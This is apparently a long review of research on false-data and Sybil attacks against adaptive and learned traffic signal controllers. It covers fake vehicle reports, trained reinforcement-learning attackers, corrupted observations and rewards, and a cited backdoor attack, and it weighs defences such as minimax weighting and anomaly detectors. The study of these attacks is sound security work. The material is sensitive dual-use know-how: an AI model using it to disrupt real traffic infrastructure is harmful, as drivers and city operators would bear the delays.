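Certificates address the most direct cause. If each vehicle could use only one certificate at a time, and the signal counted certificates, a colluder could not pose as more than one vehicle. The one-certificate limit is hard to enforce, though. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) argues that a central trusted authority may not be feasible for vehicle networks, because vehicles move and their connections keep changing. It therefore favours limiting the damage from false identities as well as trying to prevent them.

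Even a perfect limit on identities would not prevent all false reports. In the model from *Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (2018), roadside equipment authenticates every vehicle, but drivers can still misstate their vehicle's class to get into a better lane. Newer systems with cooperative perception are harder to protect because vehicles share what their sensors detect, including other vehicles, so one properly certified car may legitimately report ten others. Li, Zhu and Feng, in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, have already trained a black-box attack on signals that use such data.

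Frequent policy updates look like the weakest of the proposals. An update could make a learned strategy obsolete, but a colluder who always claims ten has nothing to relearn, because any useful policy will still tend to give green to roads that appear busy. Updates would also have to be very frequent to stop attackers who do train, since Saleh and colleagues needed only two simulated episodes of ordinary traffic to copy their controller.

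Retraining the controller to resist collusion would require examples of false reports and some independent measure of the true queues. If the system calculated its rewards from the vehicles' own reports, it would learn from the same false data. Pei and colleagues cut MA2C's average queue in Monaco from 19.35 to 13.69 vehicles by retraining it on difficult traffic patterns, but this taught the controller to handle real surges in demand rather than false reports.

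Anomaly detection is more promising, because ten cars cannot fit in the space of one. A queued car and the gap in front of it take up about 7.5 metres, so a 50-metre stretch of lane holds six or seven cars, and a report of ten must be false. But a colluder could still claim a full lane if the detector rejected only impossible totals. With Chu and colleagues' scaling, that would lower the reading from 2 to about 1.3, still more than six times the true reading of 0.2.

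Better checks follow individual vehicles over time. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control* (2017) looks for impossible overtaking, unusual speeds and vehicles that do not react to signals as drivers normally would. It also uses nearby vehicles to confirm reported positions, though this is less reliable when those vehicles may be colluding. In simulations with several intersections, a combination of these checks correctly identified the false data and was essential for limiting its effect on the signals.

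Another clue is that fake vehicles tend to follow the same path as the car that creates them. Real cars on the same route do this too, as *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) points out, so a detector must distinguish fake vehicles from an ordinary line of traffic. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) includes attacks that make the fakes more convincing by rebroadcasting nearby vehicles' messages under false identities, with movements that closely resemble normal traffic.

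A colluding car in Monaco only needs its fake data to pass these checks until it has crossed the intersection. A detector that needs a minute of movement data might identify the car correctly but too late to withhold the green light. The detection could still help an operator revoke the car's certificate, which would make repeated cheating on a daily commute much riskier.

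## Fake vehicles aimed at several intersections at once

A Sybil attacker can send false identities to several signals at once without driving past any of them, whereas the colluders in Monaco needed a real car at every signal they deceived. Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq (2023) simulated this kind of attack in *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems*, first released in 2020. The attack nearly doubled the average wait at three learned signals, which then performed worse than actuated signals that were not under attack.

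The term "Sybil attack" comes from peer-to-peer networks. Douceur pointed out in 2002 that one participant with many identities can control a large part of such a network, and that nobody can fully prevent this without a central authority to vouch for each identity.

Al Mallah and colleagues give two reasons for spreading fake vehicles across several intersections. The attack disrupts more traffic, and each controller receives fewer fakes, so an alarm triggered by unusual traffic at one controller is less likely to go off. They assume an attacker who has watched the intersections for a long time and knows when an attack would do the most harm, such as at rush hour.

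### Actuated signals in downtown Montréal

The first of the two experiments has no learned controller, because Montréal had not installed networked adaptive signals. It simulates about four square kilometres of the city centre between 8 and 9 a.m., using the city's signal plans and travel demand from a 2013 survey. It leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and trucks.

Al Mallah and colleagues first attacked the junction where drivers normally lost the most time. Its actuated signal allows greens of 5 to 45 seconds and ends them early after a three-second gap in traffic, which fake vehicles can fill. The attack added about 23 seconds to the average trip. When they attacked this junction and two of its neighbours together, the increase was about 34 seconds. (The text calls these figures time loss and the captions call them waiting time, which SUMO measures differently.)

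The second increase is about 50% larger than the first, but this doesn't show that coordination made the attack stronger, because the three-junction average includes two junctions that the single attack left out, each with its own traffic. The three signals also worked independently, so false data at one could affect the others only through its effect on traffic, not through messages.

### Three learned signals on a grid

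The second experiment uses an artificial grid of 100 intersections. Learned controllers run three of them, and actuated signals run the rest. The three controllers share one policy, which was trained in normal traffic with proximal policy optimization, the method also used in Cologne. At each intersection, the policy receives the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles and the state of the lights, then decides whether to change the lights. Its reward penalises delay and each change of lights.

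The policy relies on average speeds, so the attacker adds slow fake vehicles to make a road look congested. Al Mallah and colleagues used an attack that targets the phase where false data cause the most delay. It is simpler than the best attack their theory could produce.

With actuated control at all the intersections and no attack, the average wait around the three junctions was 154.3 seconds per trip. Learned control cut this by about 52.4 seconds, and the attack then added about 97.7:

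learned control without an attack: 154.3 − 52.4 = 101.9 seconds

learned control under attack: 101.9 + 97.7 = 199.6 seconds

difference from actuated control: 199.6 − 154.3 = 45.3 seconds

Under attack, the learned signals made drivers wait 29% longer than the actuated ones did. In Cologne, the learned controller still beat a fixed timetable under every realizable attack, but its waits before the attacks were about a seventh as long as the timetable's. On the grid, learning had cut waits by about a third. An attack that doubles waits cancels the benefit of any controller that had cut waits by less than half.

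This comparison is unfair to the learned signals in one respect, because Al Mallah and colleagues did not attack the actuated signals on the grid. Their Montréal results show that fake vehicles can delay traffic at actuated signals too, but the two experiments differ too much to predict how the grid's actuated signals would have performed under attack.

The grid experiment also cannot show what the attacker gained by targeting three signals, because it did not test fake vehicles at only one of them. The paper does not give the number of fake vehicles at each signal, so the 97.7 seconds cannot be compared with the effect of ten or twenty per lane in Cologne.

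### Choosing how much of each road's data to use

The defence limits how much any one road's reports can influence the controller, without trying to identify fake vehicles or reconstruct the true data. It does this using a *minimax game*, a mathematical contest in which one side tries to minimise its worst possible loss.

The first step is to estimate how much harm an attacker could do on each road. Al Mallah and colleagues use the road's spare capacity, meaning the largest flow it could carry minus its present flow. An attacker can add more fake vehicles to a road with more spare capacity before the reported flow becomes implausible.

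They calculate the largest flow from a simple model in which speed falls in a straight line as the road fills up. Flow is the number of vehicles per kilometre multiplied by their speed. It is highest when the road is half as dense as in a complete jam and traffic moves at half its free speed, so

largest flow = free speed × jam density / 4

For a lane with a free speed of 50 km/h and 133 vehicles per kilometre in a jam, this gives a capacity of about 1,660 vehicles an hour. If 1,060 vehicles an hour are using the lane, its spare capacity is about 600 an hour.

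Next, the attacker divides the fake vehicles among the roads, and the controller gives each road a weight. A weight of 0.6 means the controller uses 60% of the vehicles reported there. Neither side knows the other's choice. If the attacker targets one road, the harm is that road's spare capacity multiplied by its weight. Fake vehicles on a road with a weight of zero cannot mislead the controller, but the weights must add up to 1, so the controller cannot ignore every road.

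Suppose road A has a spare capacity of 600 vehicles an hour and road B has 200. The table shows the harm under three choices of weights.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Harm if A is attacked | Harm if B is attacked | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The last row is the solution. Giving A more weight would raise the harm from an attack on A above 150, and giving it less would do the same for an attack on B. To find this point, let w be A's weight and set the two harms equal: 600w = 200(1 − w), so w = 0.25. By the same reasoning, with more roads, each road's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its spare capacity.

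The attacker, in turn, can guarantee an expected harm of 150, whatever weights the controller picks, by putting a quarter of the fakes on A and three quarters on B. Most of the fakes go to B, which has less room for them, because the controller relies on B more.

The calculation requires each road's current flow. Al Mallah and colleagues took it from the simulation, but a real controller might have to estimate it from the same messages that the attacker falsifies. If 500 fake vehicles an hour on A counted towards its flow, its spare capacity would appear to fall from 600 to 100. The weight of A would then rise from 25% to 67%, so the controller would rely more on the road under attack. Separate detectors could prevent this, but a city that had them could use their counts instead of the messages to control the signal.

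Flow is also low both on a nearly empty road, which has few vehicles, and on a jammed road, where vehicles barely move. The formula calculates a lot of spare capacity in both cases, so the controller could give little weight to a road with a long real queue.

### How much the defence helped

Al Mallah and colleagues report that the minimax weights improved time loss under attack by about 48.9%. This figure comes from the grid, although the abstract gives it right after describing the Montréal data. They also report that a simpler rule, which uses half the vehicles on every road, improved time loss by about 26.5%.

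The paper does not say whether these percentages refer to the whole wait of 199.6 seconds or only to the 97.7 seconds added by the attack. The average waits, in seconds, would be:

| Defence under attack | If the percentage is of the whole wait | If it is of the added wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 199.6 | 199.6 |
| Half the vehicles on every road | 146.7 | 173.7 |
| Minimax weights | 102.0 | 151.8 |

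The last column is more plausible. Al Mallah and colleagues say that the defended signals performed worse than learned signals without an attack, which averaged a wait of 101.9 seconds, but better than actuated signals, which averaged 154.3. A wait of 151.8 seconds fits both statements, whereas 102.0 would mean that the defence had removed almost all of the attack's effect. If the last column is right, the defended signals beat actuated control by only 2.5 seconds, and with the simpler rule they did worse than actuated control.

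The defence also discards accurate data when nobody is attacking. Al Mallah and colleagues report a resulting performance loss of about 25% compared with learned control with no attack and no defence. If that figure refers to waiting time, the average rises from 101.9 to about 127 seconds, which is still below the 154.3 seconds under actuated control.

They argue that this delay is small enough to justify the defence even without an attack. However, if the defence adds 25 seconds of waiting on a normal day and saves 48 during an attack, leaving it on all the time reduces average waiting only if attacks are under way more than about a third of the time. If the 48.9% refers to the whole wait, the threshold is about a fifth. Elsewhere they suggest turning the defence on only when the controller detects a possible attack. This would avoid most of the added delay but requires a detector, and they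 designed the defence to work without one.

It is also unclear why the simpler rule helped. Al Mallah and colleagues say that the weights determine how many vehicles go into each road's average speed. If ten real cars are moving at 10 metres per second and ten fakes are standing still, the average is 5. Dropping half of the vehicles at random leaves the average at about 5, because it removes real and fake ones in roughly equal proportion. The model also calculates density, which does fall when vehicles are dropped, so the benefit may come from that. Otherwise the benefit must depend on which vehicles the rule drops, and the paper does not explain how the rule chooses them.

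Some of the minimax defence's advantage over the simpler rule may also come from discarding more data rather than from how it distributed the weights. The weights add up to 1 across the twelve road segments around the three junctions, so they average about 8%, far below the 50% in the simpler rule. Unless Al Mallah and colleagues rescaled them, the minimax defence discarded much more data.

### Training the attacker

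The attack on the grid followed a fixed plan, but Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained their attacker by reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*. The attacker targets a single intersection whose signal controller uses a rule that was not learned. Every five seconds, the controller gives green to the compatible pair of movements with the highest average waiting time.

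Under this rule, adding fake vehicles to a road can reduce its green time, whereas with the controller in Cologne they increased it for the attacker's road. Dasgupta, Hollis and colleagues (2021), in *An Innovative Attack Modelling and Attack Detection Approach*, explain that a moving vehicle has a waiting time of zero, so moving fakes lower a road's average. If five cars have each waited 30 seconds, the average is 30. Adding five moving fakes reduces it to 15, and a conflicting road with an average of 20 now gets the green. Dasgupta and colleagues adjusted the rate of fake vehicles by trial and error to congest one approach without a sudden jump in traffic.

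Irfan and colleagues trained an attacker to choose where to add fake vehicles, including in the left-turn lanes. Its reward rises with congestion and falls with each vehicle it adds. Training lasted 100 episodes of 1,000 simulation steps each, but congestion levelled off after 11 episodes. Before the attack, the average wait was under 10 seconds for every movement. Irfan and colleagues include graphs showing much longer waits on all four approaches during the attack, but they don't report an average increase.

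The trained attacker added about 1,000 vehicles per episode, or one per step. If each step lasted a second, SUMO's default, it added 3,600 vehicles an hour at one intersection. Each fake vehicle obeys traffic rules, but a detector that compared total arrivals with normal traffic should flag them easily.

Irfan and colleagues also had to work around a flaw in the SUMO simulation, which represents a Sybil vehicle as a car on the road, so real cars brake behind it. They removed any fake that decelerated by more than about 1 m/s², slightly harder than most fakes braked on an open road. An earlier attack model without this step caused longer waits for traffic going straight ahead. This may be partly because its fakes physically blocked the road, but that model also added more fakes.

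The same flaw may affect the results from Montréal and the grid. Al Mallah and colleagues left the fake vehicles' waiting times out of their averages, but they do not describe any way for real cars to pass through the fakes. If real cars queued behind fake ones, some of the added 97.7 seconds came from an obstruction that a real Sybil attack could not create.

Irfan and colleagues left tests against learned controllers to future work. Li and colleagues have since trained an attacker that raised average delay under a learned controller by 62.5%. It creates one fake connected vehicle, which reports detecting other fake vehicles. The attacker chooses how many of these to add and on which roads, and its reward balances total delay against the number of fakes. Li and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker receives the same traffic data as the controller. Extra knowledge helped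 little in Cologne, where the attacker could only exaggerate one road's queue, but a trained attacker has more to learn when it can choose among several roads.

Data from neighbouring intersections can help expose fakes. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the number of vehicles on the attacked road and raised an alarm when the prediction was off by more than three vehicles. With data from that road alone, the alarm went off only about 22 minutes after the attack began, because the fakes arrived slowly enough for the predictions to follow them. A second version, which also used traffic at the intersection upstream, flagged the periods when the fakes pushed up the count. However, an attacker could add matching fakes upstream too, so that the extra vehicles would seem to have come from there.

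## The same false data sent to controllers that were not learned

Fake vehicles slowed traffic at Montréal's actuated signals, and Irfan and colleagues used them to mislead a controller that follows a simple written rule. Controllers that were not learned can therefore be vulnerable to false data too. It is harder to determine whether learning makes a controller more vulnerable.

### Half a vehicle at the stop line

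In *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe a 2018 experiment in which several of them sent false data to ordinary actuated signals. The team identified four possible targets at a connected intersection: the signal controller, the vehicle detectors, the roadside unit that exchanges messages with vehicles, and the vehicles' onboard units. Changing the signal plan directly would usually require physical access to roadside equipment, so the team considered only false data from detectors and onboard units.

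The team treated the attack as an optimization problem. The attacker chooses where to falsify the vehicle count, and whether to raise or lower it, to make total delay as large as possible. One constraint limits the number of places, and another limits the change in each count to half a vehicle per 30-metre stretch of road. (The simulation treats traffic as a fluid, so half vehicles are possible.)

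The test intersection had four phases, each with 10 to 40 seconds of green. For the actuated signal, the team simulated all 80 combinations of which phases to attack and whether to hide vehicles or add fake ones in each. Total delay was 38,396 seconds without an attack and about six times as much under the worst attack, which hid vehicles going straight on the busier road and added fake ones on the other road.

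Half a vehicle can matter this much because an actuated signal uses so little data. In the simulation, a green light ended when the last stretch before the stop line was less than a quarter full, a threshold of about one vehicle in a single lane.

The minimum and maximum green times did not prevent the jam, because they limit the length of each green, not the delay that builds up over many cycles. Suppose false data hold the busy phase at 10 seconds of green and two others at 40, and the fourth gets 10. The busy phase then gets a tenth of the green time. A lane that could release 1,800 vehicles an hour under a constant green releases 180, so if 700 arrive each hour, the queue grows by more than 500 an hour.

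Some attacks backfired. Hiding vehicles in both left-turn phases reduced total delay by 5%, because the signal ended greens that it would otherwise have extended for light traffic.

The team also attacked an adaptive controller that was not learned. It calculates the signal plan with the lowest total delay for all approaching vehicles. The worst attack raised its delay by 34%, to 41,199 seconds, only 7% more than the actuated signal caused without an attack. The team concluded that adaptive control is more robust because it considers the whole approach rather than the last few metres.

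But the attacker had fewer options against the adaptive controller. The worst attack on the actuated signal hid vehicles in one phase while adding them in others. The team never tried this combination on the adaptive controller, because each of the 30 attacks either added vehicles on every chosen approach or removed them from every one. This may partly explain why the actuated signal had six times the delay while the adaptive controller had a 34% increase.

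On a simulated road in Ann Arbor with six actuated signals, an attacker could jam several intersections by falsifying data for only one phase. The attack hid the main road's traffic at the second intersection, so the signal there ended the main road's green at its minimum length every time. The queue spilled back into the third intersection, then the fourth and fifth. Finding the worst set of up to four phases took 87,440 simulations, but a shortcut that added one phase at a time found an almost equally damaging attack in 148.

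### One car against a planning algorithm

In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) found that how easily a single car can mislead a controller that plans for every vehicle in view depends on how far ahead the controller plans. They studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real intersections. Their attacker controls one vehicle, which could be parked nearby, and sends messages that carry valid signatures but give a false position and speed.

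I-SIG estimates when each vehicle will reach the stop line and searches for the best sequence and length of greens. In theory it can plan as many stages as it needs to serve every vehicle, but by default it plans only two, which gives each phase a single green. It first selects the plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, then chooses the one with the least delay. If a vehicle appears likely to arrive very late, the plan therefore extends the green for it while real vehicles wait on other roads.

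Chen and colleagues tried every possible false report on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, with all vehicles connected. The worst report for each snapshot raised estimated total delay by 68.1% on average. With five planning stages, I-SIG could postpone the late vehicle to a later green, and the increase fell to 11.5%. If delay without I-SIG is 1, these figures give:

I-SIG without an attack: 1 − 0.266 = 0.734

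under attack, two stages: 0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234

under attack, five stages: 0.734 × 1.115 = 0.818

With two stages, one car turns a 26.6% improvement into a 23.4% loss. With five, I-SIG keeps most of its benefit.

The developers chose two stages because the roadside computer must finish planning within the minimum green time, usually 5 to 7 seconds, and planning even three stages took more than 3 seconds. The choice seemed harmless because, without an attack, two stages caused only 6.5% more delay than five.

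More stages made things worse when some vehicles were not connected. I-SIG must then estimate where those vehicles are. It treats the farthest stopped connected car in a lane as the end of the queue and assumes that vehicles fill the space ahead of it, one every 6.56 metres. One false report of a car stopped at the far end of an empty 300-metre lane can therefore make I-SIG estimate a queue of about 45 vehicles.

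Chen and colleagues then ran hour-long simulations using the layout and measured traffic of a real intersection, with an attack at every planning decision. Total delay increased as follows:

| Connected vehicles | Two stages (default) | Five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The large increases in the last column come from repeated attacks. On single snapshots with partly connected traffic, the same kind of false report caused an increase of only about 34%. Repeated attacks have a larger effect because a five-stage plan can make some vehicles wait for a later green, and the attacker can then delay them again. Left-turn queues outgrew their lanes and blocked traffic going straight. In one run, about 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally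 takes half a minute.

### Attackers who have to learn the controller

Chen and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of I-SIG's algorithm. Huang, Feng and colleagues assumed an attacker without that knowledge in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, first released in 2020 and presented at a workshop in 2021. This attacker imitates the controller with decision trees, chains of if-then rules that predict the length of each green light. When this copy ran the signal in place of I-SIG, total delay rose by only 1.5%.

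One false vehicle per planning decision then raised total delay by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%. Both figures are well below the 66.7% in Chen and colleagues' test, but the attacker's lack of knowledge may not explain the gap, because the two studies used different intersections and traffic. Huang and colleagues' attacker also looked for the report that would change the signal plan the most, which is not always the one that causes the most delay.

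Feng and colleagues showed that the attack on I-SIG works over real radio links by repeating it with real radio equipment and simulated traffic at Mcity, a University of Michigan test site. They added one false vehicle per signal cycle, which followed the car ahead like a normal driver until it had to slow down to deceive the controller. Average delay rose by 23.0% when every vehicle was connected and by 17.6% when half were. A false stopped car that created an imaginary queue of 15 vehicles raised the average delay by 8.7%.

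The attack by Li and colleagues, which raised average delay by 62.5%, comes closest to repeating this on a learned controller. According to their poster, the controller receives the number and relative speed of vehicles on each stretch of road, the current phase and how long it has lasted. It then either keeps that phase or moves to the next in a fixed order. The 62.5% is close to the 66.7% for I-SIG with two stages, but this is a coincidence, because the tests were very different. The fake vehicle in the attack on the learned controller can report a whole group of others, while the one in the I-SIG attack can misreport only itself.

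### Does learning add a weakness of its own?

The simplest attacks work because controllers accept the data they receive without checking it. In Cologne, blind exaggeration did as much harm as an informed attack, so Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the reporting channel rather than the policy. The same exaggeration should work on any controller, learned or engineered, that gives longer queues more green time.

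Researchers have also studied false-data attacks on controllers that were not learned. *Falsified Data Attack on Backpressure-based Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Yen, Ghosal and Zhang, 2018) examines rules related to MaxPressure, the unlearned method that performed well in Cologne. Even fixed-time control can depend on outside data. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models an attacker who falsifies readings from the sensors that measure traffic flow, which could presumably distort the next timetable that engineers set.

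The argument that learning adds risk begins with how neural networks respond to unusual inputs. Qu and colleagues cite several studies in which deep reinforcement learning was highly vulnerable to attack. In traffic control, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) found that controllers trained without sensor failures could perform extremely badly when their inputs changed even slightly.

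Training can reduce this sensitivity. In the same paper, controllers trained with sensors that failed about 16% of the time still outperformed fixed-time and actuated controllers that received accurate data. However, the sensors failed at random and reported zero vehicles when they did, so the result does not show how the controllers would handle a deliberately faked queue. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) also found that training on varied traffic made a controller more robust to unfamiliar demand, but left faulty data to future work.

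Retraining a learned controller can also change how vulnerable it is, as the differences between the six Cologne controllers show. A city with learned signals would therefore have to repeat its security tests after every retraining, even if the training method stayed the same. By contrast, two actuated signals with identical settings would respond identically to the same data.

It would also be harder to find the cause of a failure in a learned controller. Chen and colleagues traced I-SIG's problem to a single setting and could work out why changing it would help. A neural network's weights have no comparable setting to adjust. But readable code did not make I-SIG predictable. Its developers tested the two-stage limit and missed the danger. The five-stage version almost solved the problem when all vehicles were connected, but one car could still nearly triple delay when only half were.

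The most damaging attack in Cologne could hide real vehicles. An attacker who can do that is also dangerous to simple controllers, as the sixfold delay at the actuated signal shows, so the Cologne result is weak evidence that learning was to blame. The harm measured so far gives little reason to think that learned controllers are generally easier to deceive. The evidence better supports the concern that their behaviour under attack is harder to predict from their design.

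### What a fair comparison would need

To isolate the effect of learning, an experiment would have to give both controllers the same intersection, traffic, data and limits on green time, and tune both with equal care. The attacker would have the same powers against both, but would search for the worst attack on each separately rather than send both the same false data, because the same fake vehicles can give a road more green time under one controller and less under another. The learned controller would also have to be trained several times, so that the result did not depend on one fragile policy.

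The comparison should report the delay under attack as well as the percentage increase. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* found that learned control reduced delay by 11% to 31%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with well-tuned actuated control. An attack would have to raise the learned controller's delay by 12% to cancel the smallest of these savings and by 45% to cancel the largest. The delay under learned control could therefore rise by a larger percentage than the delay under actuated control and still be shorter.

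None of the experiments described so far meets all these conditions. The 2018 comparison of actuated and adaptive signals tested both on the same intersection and traffic, but neither controller was learned, and the attacker had different options against each. On the grid of 100 intersections, Al Mallah and colleagues attacked only the learned signals. *MDRC* tested a method of repairing corrupted data with both learned and rule-based controllers, but it aimed to evaluate the repair, not to find out which kind of controller is easier to attack.

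An experiment that sends the same false data to learned controllers and to controllers that were not learned compares only their algorithms. A city that replaced actuated signals with a learned controller fed by vehicle messages would also change its data source. Feng and colleagues consider traditional loop detectors, which sit in the road and don't transmit wirelessly, less exposed to cyberattack than wireless ones. A learned controller can also use loop detectors, so a city could adopt one without relying on messages from passing cars.

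## One compromised intersection in a network of learned signals

Loop detectors don't protect against an attacker who has broken into a controller. That attacker can alter the observation after it arrives, the reward the policy learns from, the messages sent to neighbouring signals, or the phase drivers see.

An attacker who takes over the signal phase needs the least knowledge, because the policy's choice no longer matters. Altering the observation requires working out which false numbers will lead to a bad choice, but an operator who inspects the policy will find nothing wrong with it. False messages to neighbouring intersections can cause mistakes there while the compromised intersection runs well. A false reward matters only while the policy is still learning. Attackers can also plant hidden behaviour that is triggered by a particular way of driving, as in *Backdoor attacks against deep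 reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023).

### How one queue blocks the next intersection

Any of these attacks can leave a busy road with too little green until its queue spills back. Suppose a lane releases 1,800 vehicles an hour while its light is green, and 700 arrive each hour. The attacker cuts the lane's share of green from 50% to 25%. With these illustrative numbers:

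capacity before the attack: 1,800 × 0.50 = 900 vehicles an hour

capacity during the attack: 1,800 × 0.25 = 450 vehicles an hour

growth of the queue: 700 − 450 = 250 vehicles an hour

A 300-metre lane holds about 40 queued vehicles, so with 250 more arriving than leaving each hour, it fills in just under ten minutes. After that, the intersection behind it can send only 450 vehicles an hour into the lane. The other 250 wait further back, where they may hold up drivers going elsewhere, and any that stop inside the intersection also block the cross street.

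The upstream controller can make this worse. A policy like the one in Cologne receives only the queues on the roads leading into its own intersection. If the drivers waiting to enter the full lane form the longest queue, the policy will tend to give them a green light they cannot use. MaxPressure wastes less green time because it also accounts for the queue beyond the intersection.

The jam also outlasts the attack. Once the lane is again getting half of the green time, its capacity exceeds arrivals by only 200 vehicles an hour, so the 40 queued vehicles take 12 minutes to clear, and those waiting further back take longer.

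A smaller cut might do little harm. This lane needs 700/1,800, or 39%, of the green to keep up with arrivals, so a cut from 50% to 40% would lengthen waits without making the queue grow indefinitely. A lane with 850 arrivals an hour needs 47%, so the same cut would make its queue keep growing. An attacker can therefore do the most damage at intersections that are near capacity.

The roads downstream of the compromised signal receive 450 vehicles an hour instead of 700, so waits there may fall. A network-wide average could therefore understate the harm to the worst-affected neighbouring intersections, because it would include these shorter waits along with the longer ones upstream.

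### How false messages and rewards spread

Each controller in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* receives 64 numbers about traffic and 15 about signals. The 15 describe the controller's own signal and four neighbouring ones, giving each signal's current phase, the time since it last changed, and whether the signal is between greens. An attacker who compromised one controller could therefore send a false phase to up to four others.

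In the Monaco network, neighbours' counts have 75% of the normal weight, so a compromised signal that reports a full lane gives its neighbours a reading of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Seven real cars in one of a neighbour's own lanes would produce a slightly lower reading, although a policy can learn to treat the two inputs differently.

A false count can also affect signals that never receive it. It can change a neighbour's phase probabilities, which the neighbour then shares with signals two intersections away from the compromised one. Checking the counts that those signals receive would not reveal the cause.

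Cooperative teams can be very sensitive to one corrupted member. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues cut a team's win rate in the video game StarCraft II from 98.9% to 0% by altering one agent's observations.

Shared training gives the attacker another way to affect distant signals. As an illustration, suppose nine signals share one policy and one reward, and each normally contributes −10, for a total of −90. If an attacker changes one signal's contribution to −100, the total becomes −180, and training uses that total to evaluate the choices of all nine signals. Random false penalties would mostly make learning slower and less reliable. But if the attacker applied the penalty whenever another signal gave green to the main road, the shared policy could learn to avoid that choice at every intersection.

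### Corrupted observations at one intersection and at four

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2021) corrupted the observations of learned signals at a single intersection and on a grid of four. *Towards Efficient and Secure Intelligent Transportation Services* (Haydari, 2024) describes the experiments in more detail.

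Each controller receives the number of vehicles and their average speed in every incoming lane, and chooses among four green phases. The controller at the single intersection receives 32 numbers. On the grid, each controller also receives its neighbours' data, for a total of 82 to 92 numbers, and its training reward includes its neighbours' rewards. For an hour, one vehicle enters the simulation every second, with a random origin and destination.

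In one of the study's two threat models, the attacker has access to the controller's input and changes every number in it by 0.007. For each number, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering it would make the controller's normal choice less likely, then moves it in that direction. If the vehicle counts are not rescaled, a change of 0.007 is less than a hundredth of a vehicle, which no false vehicle report could produce. Rounding the counts to whole vehicles would remove that part of the attack, but the changes to average speed would remain.

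In the other threat model, the attacker uses compromised or Sybil vehicles to make larger changes to selected inputs. The attacker picks a wrong phase at random, finds the inputs that most favour it over the other phases, and changes those. On the grid, the attacker altered 40% of the inputs. For the single intersection, Haydari's text also gives 40%, but a figure caption gives 10%. Haydari allows the attacker to raise or lower values, but Sybil vehicles cannot easily hide real vehicles, so this attack is only partly feasible.

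Both attacks have white-box and black-box versions. For the black-box version, the attacker trains a separate controller in a simulator, with different traffic but the same number of network layers as the target. Total waiting time rose by roughly these multiples:

| Attack | One intersection | Grid of four |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes to all inputs, white-box | 10 | 6 |
| Tiny changes to all inputs, black-box | 9 | 6 |
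| Changes to selected inputs, white-box | 10 | 6 |
| Changes to selected inputs, black-box | 5 | 3 |

Before the attacks, the learned controllers had the shortest waits on the grid and came a close second to MaxPressure at the single intersection. Under every attack, they performed worse than MaxPressure, actuated control and even fixed-time control. The conventional controllers presumably had accurate data, since both attacks rely on calculations with a neural network.

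The tenfold increase at the single intersection is close to what Saleh and colleagues found in Cologne when their attacker could raise or lower any input, whereas realizable attacks with the same limit roughly tripled waiting. This rough comparison suggests that access to the controller's input is much more dangerous than the ability to add fake vehicles on one road.

The smaller multiples on the grid do not show that a network of signals is more robust, because the grid's controllers used a different learning method and started from different waiting times. The grid results also don't show how much damage an attacker could do from one intersection, because Haydari reports waiting only for the whole network and does not say how many of the four controllers the attacker reached. The detection tests include attacked data from controllers of every input size, so the attacker probably reached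 all of them. If so, each controller was misled directly, and the experiment did not measure how harm spreads from one to the next.

Waiting times returned to normal immediately after the larger changes to selected inputs ended, but took four or five simulated hours to recover after the tiny changes to all inputs. A policy that was no longer learning should recover once the queues clear, so the slow recovery suggests that the controllers were still learning and had partly adapted to corrupted observations. Haydari does not explain the difference between the two attacks.

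### An alarm that adds up suspicious readings

Haydari and colleagues also built a detector that learns what normal observations look like. It uses three measures of how unusual a new observation is: its distance from similar normal ones, and the errors that remain after two different methods compress and reconstruct it. For each measure, the detector calculates p, the share of normal observations that were even more unusual, and turns it into a score:

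score = log(α / p)

The score is positive when p is below α, a limit the operator chooses. The detector averages the three scores and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. It raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose α is 0.05 and the threshold is 8. If an observation is more unusual than 99% of normal data on all three measures, p is 0.01 and the score is log(5), or about 1.6. Five such observations in a row trigger the alarm. A typical observation, with p at 0.5, scores about −2.3, so one unusual observation followed by a typical one leaves the total at zero. This prevents many false alarms, but in this example it also means that an attacker who falsified only every second observation would never trigger the alarm.

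Haydari and colleagues tested the detector on uninterrupted white-box attacks. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

| Attack | One intersection | Grid of four |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes to all inputs | 0.990 | 0.964 |
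| Changes to selected inputs | 0.999 | 0.998 |

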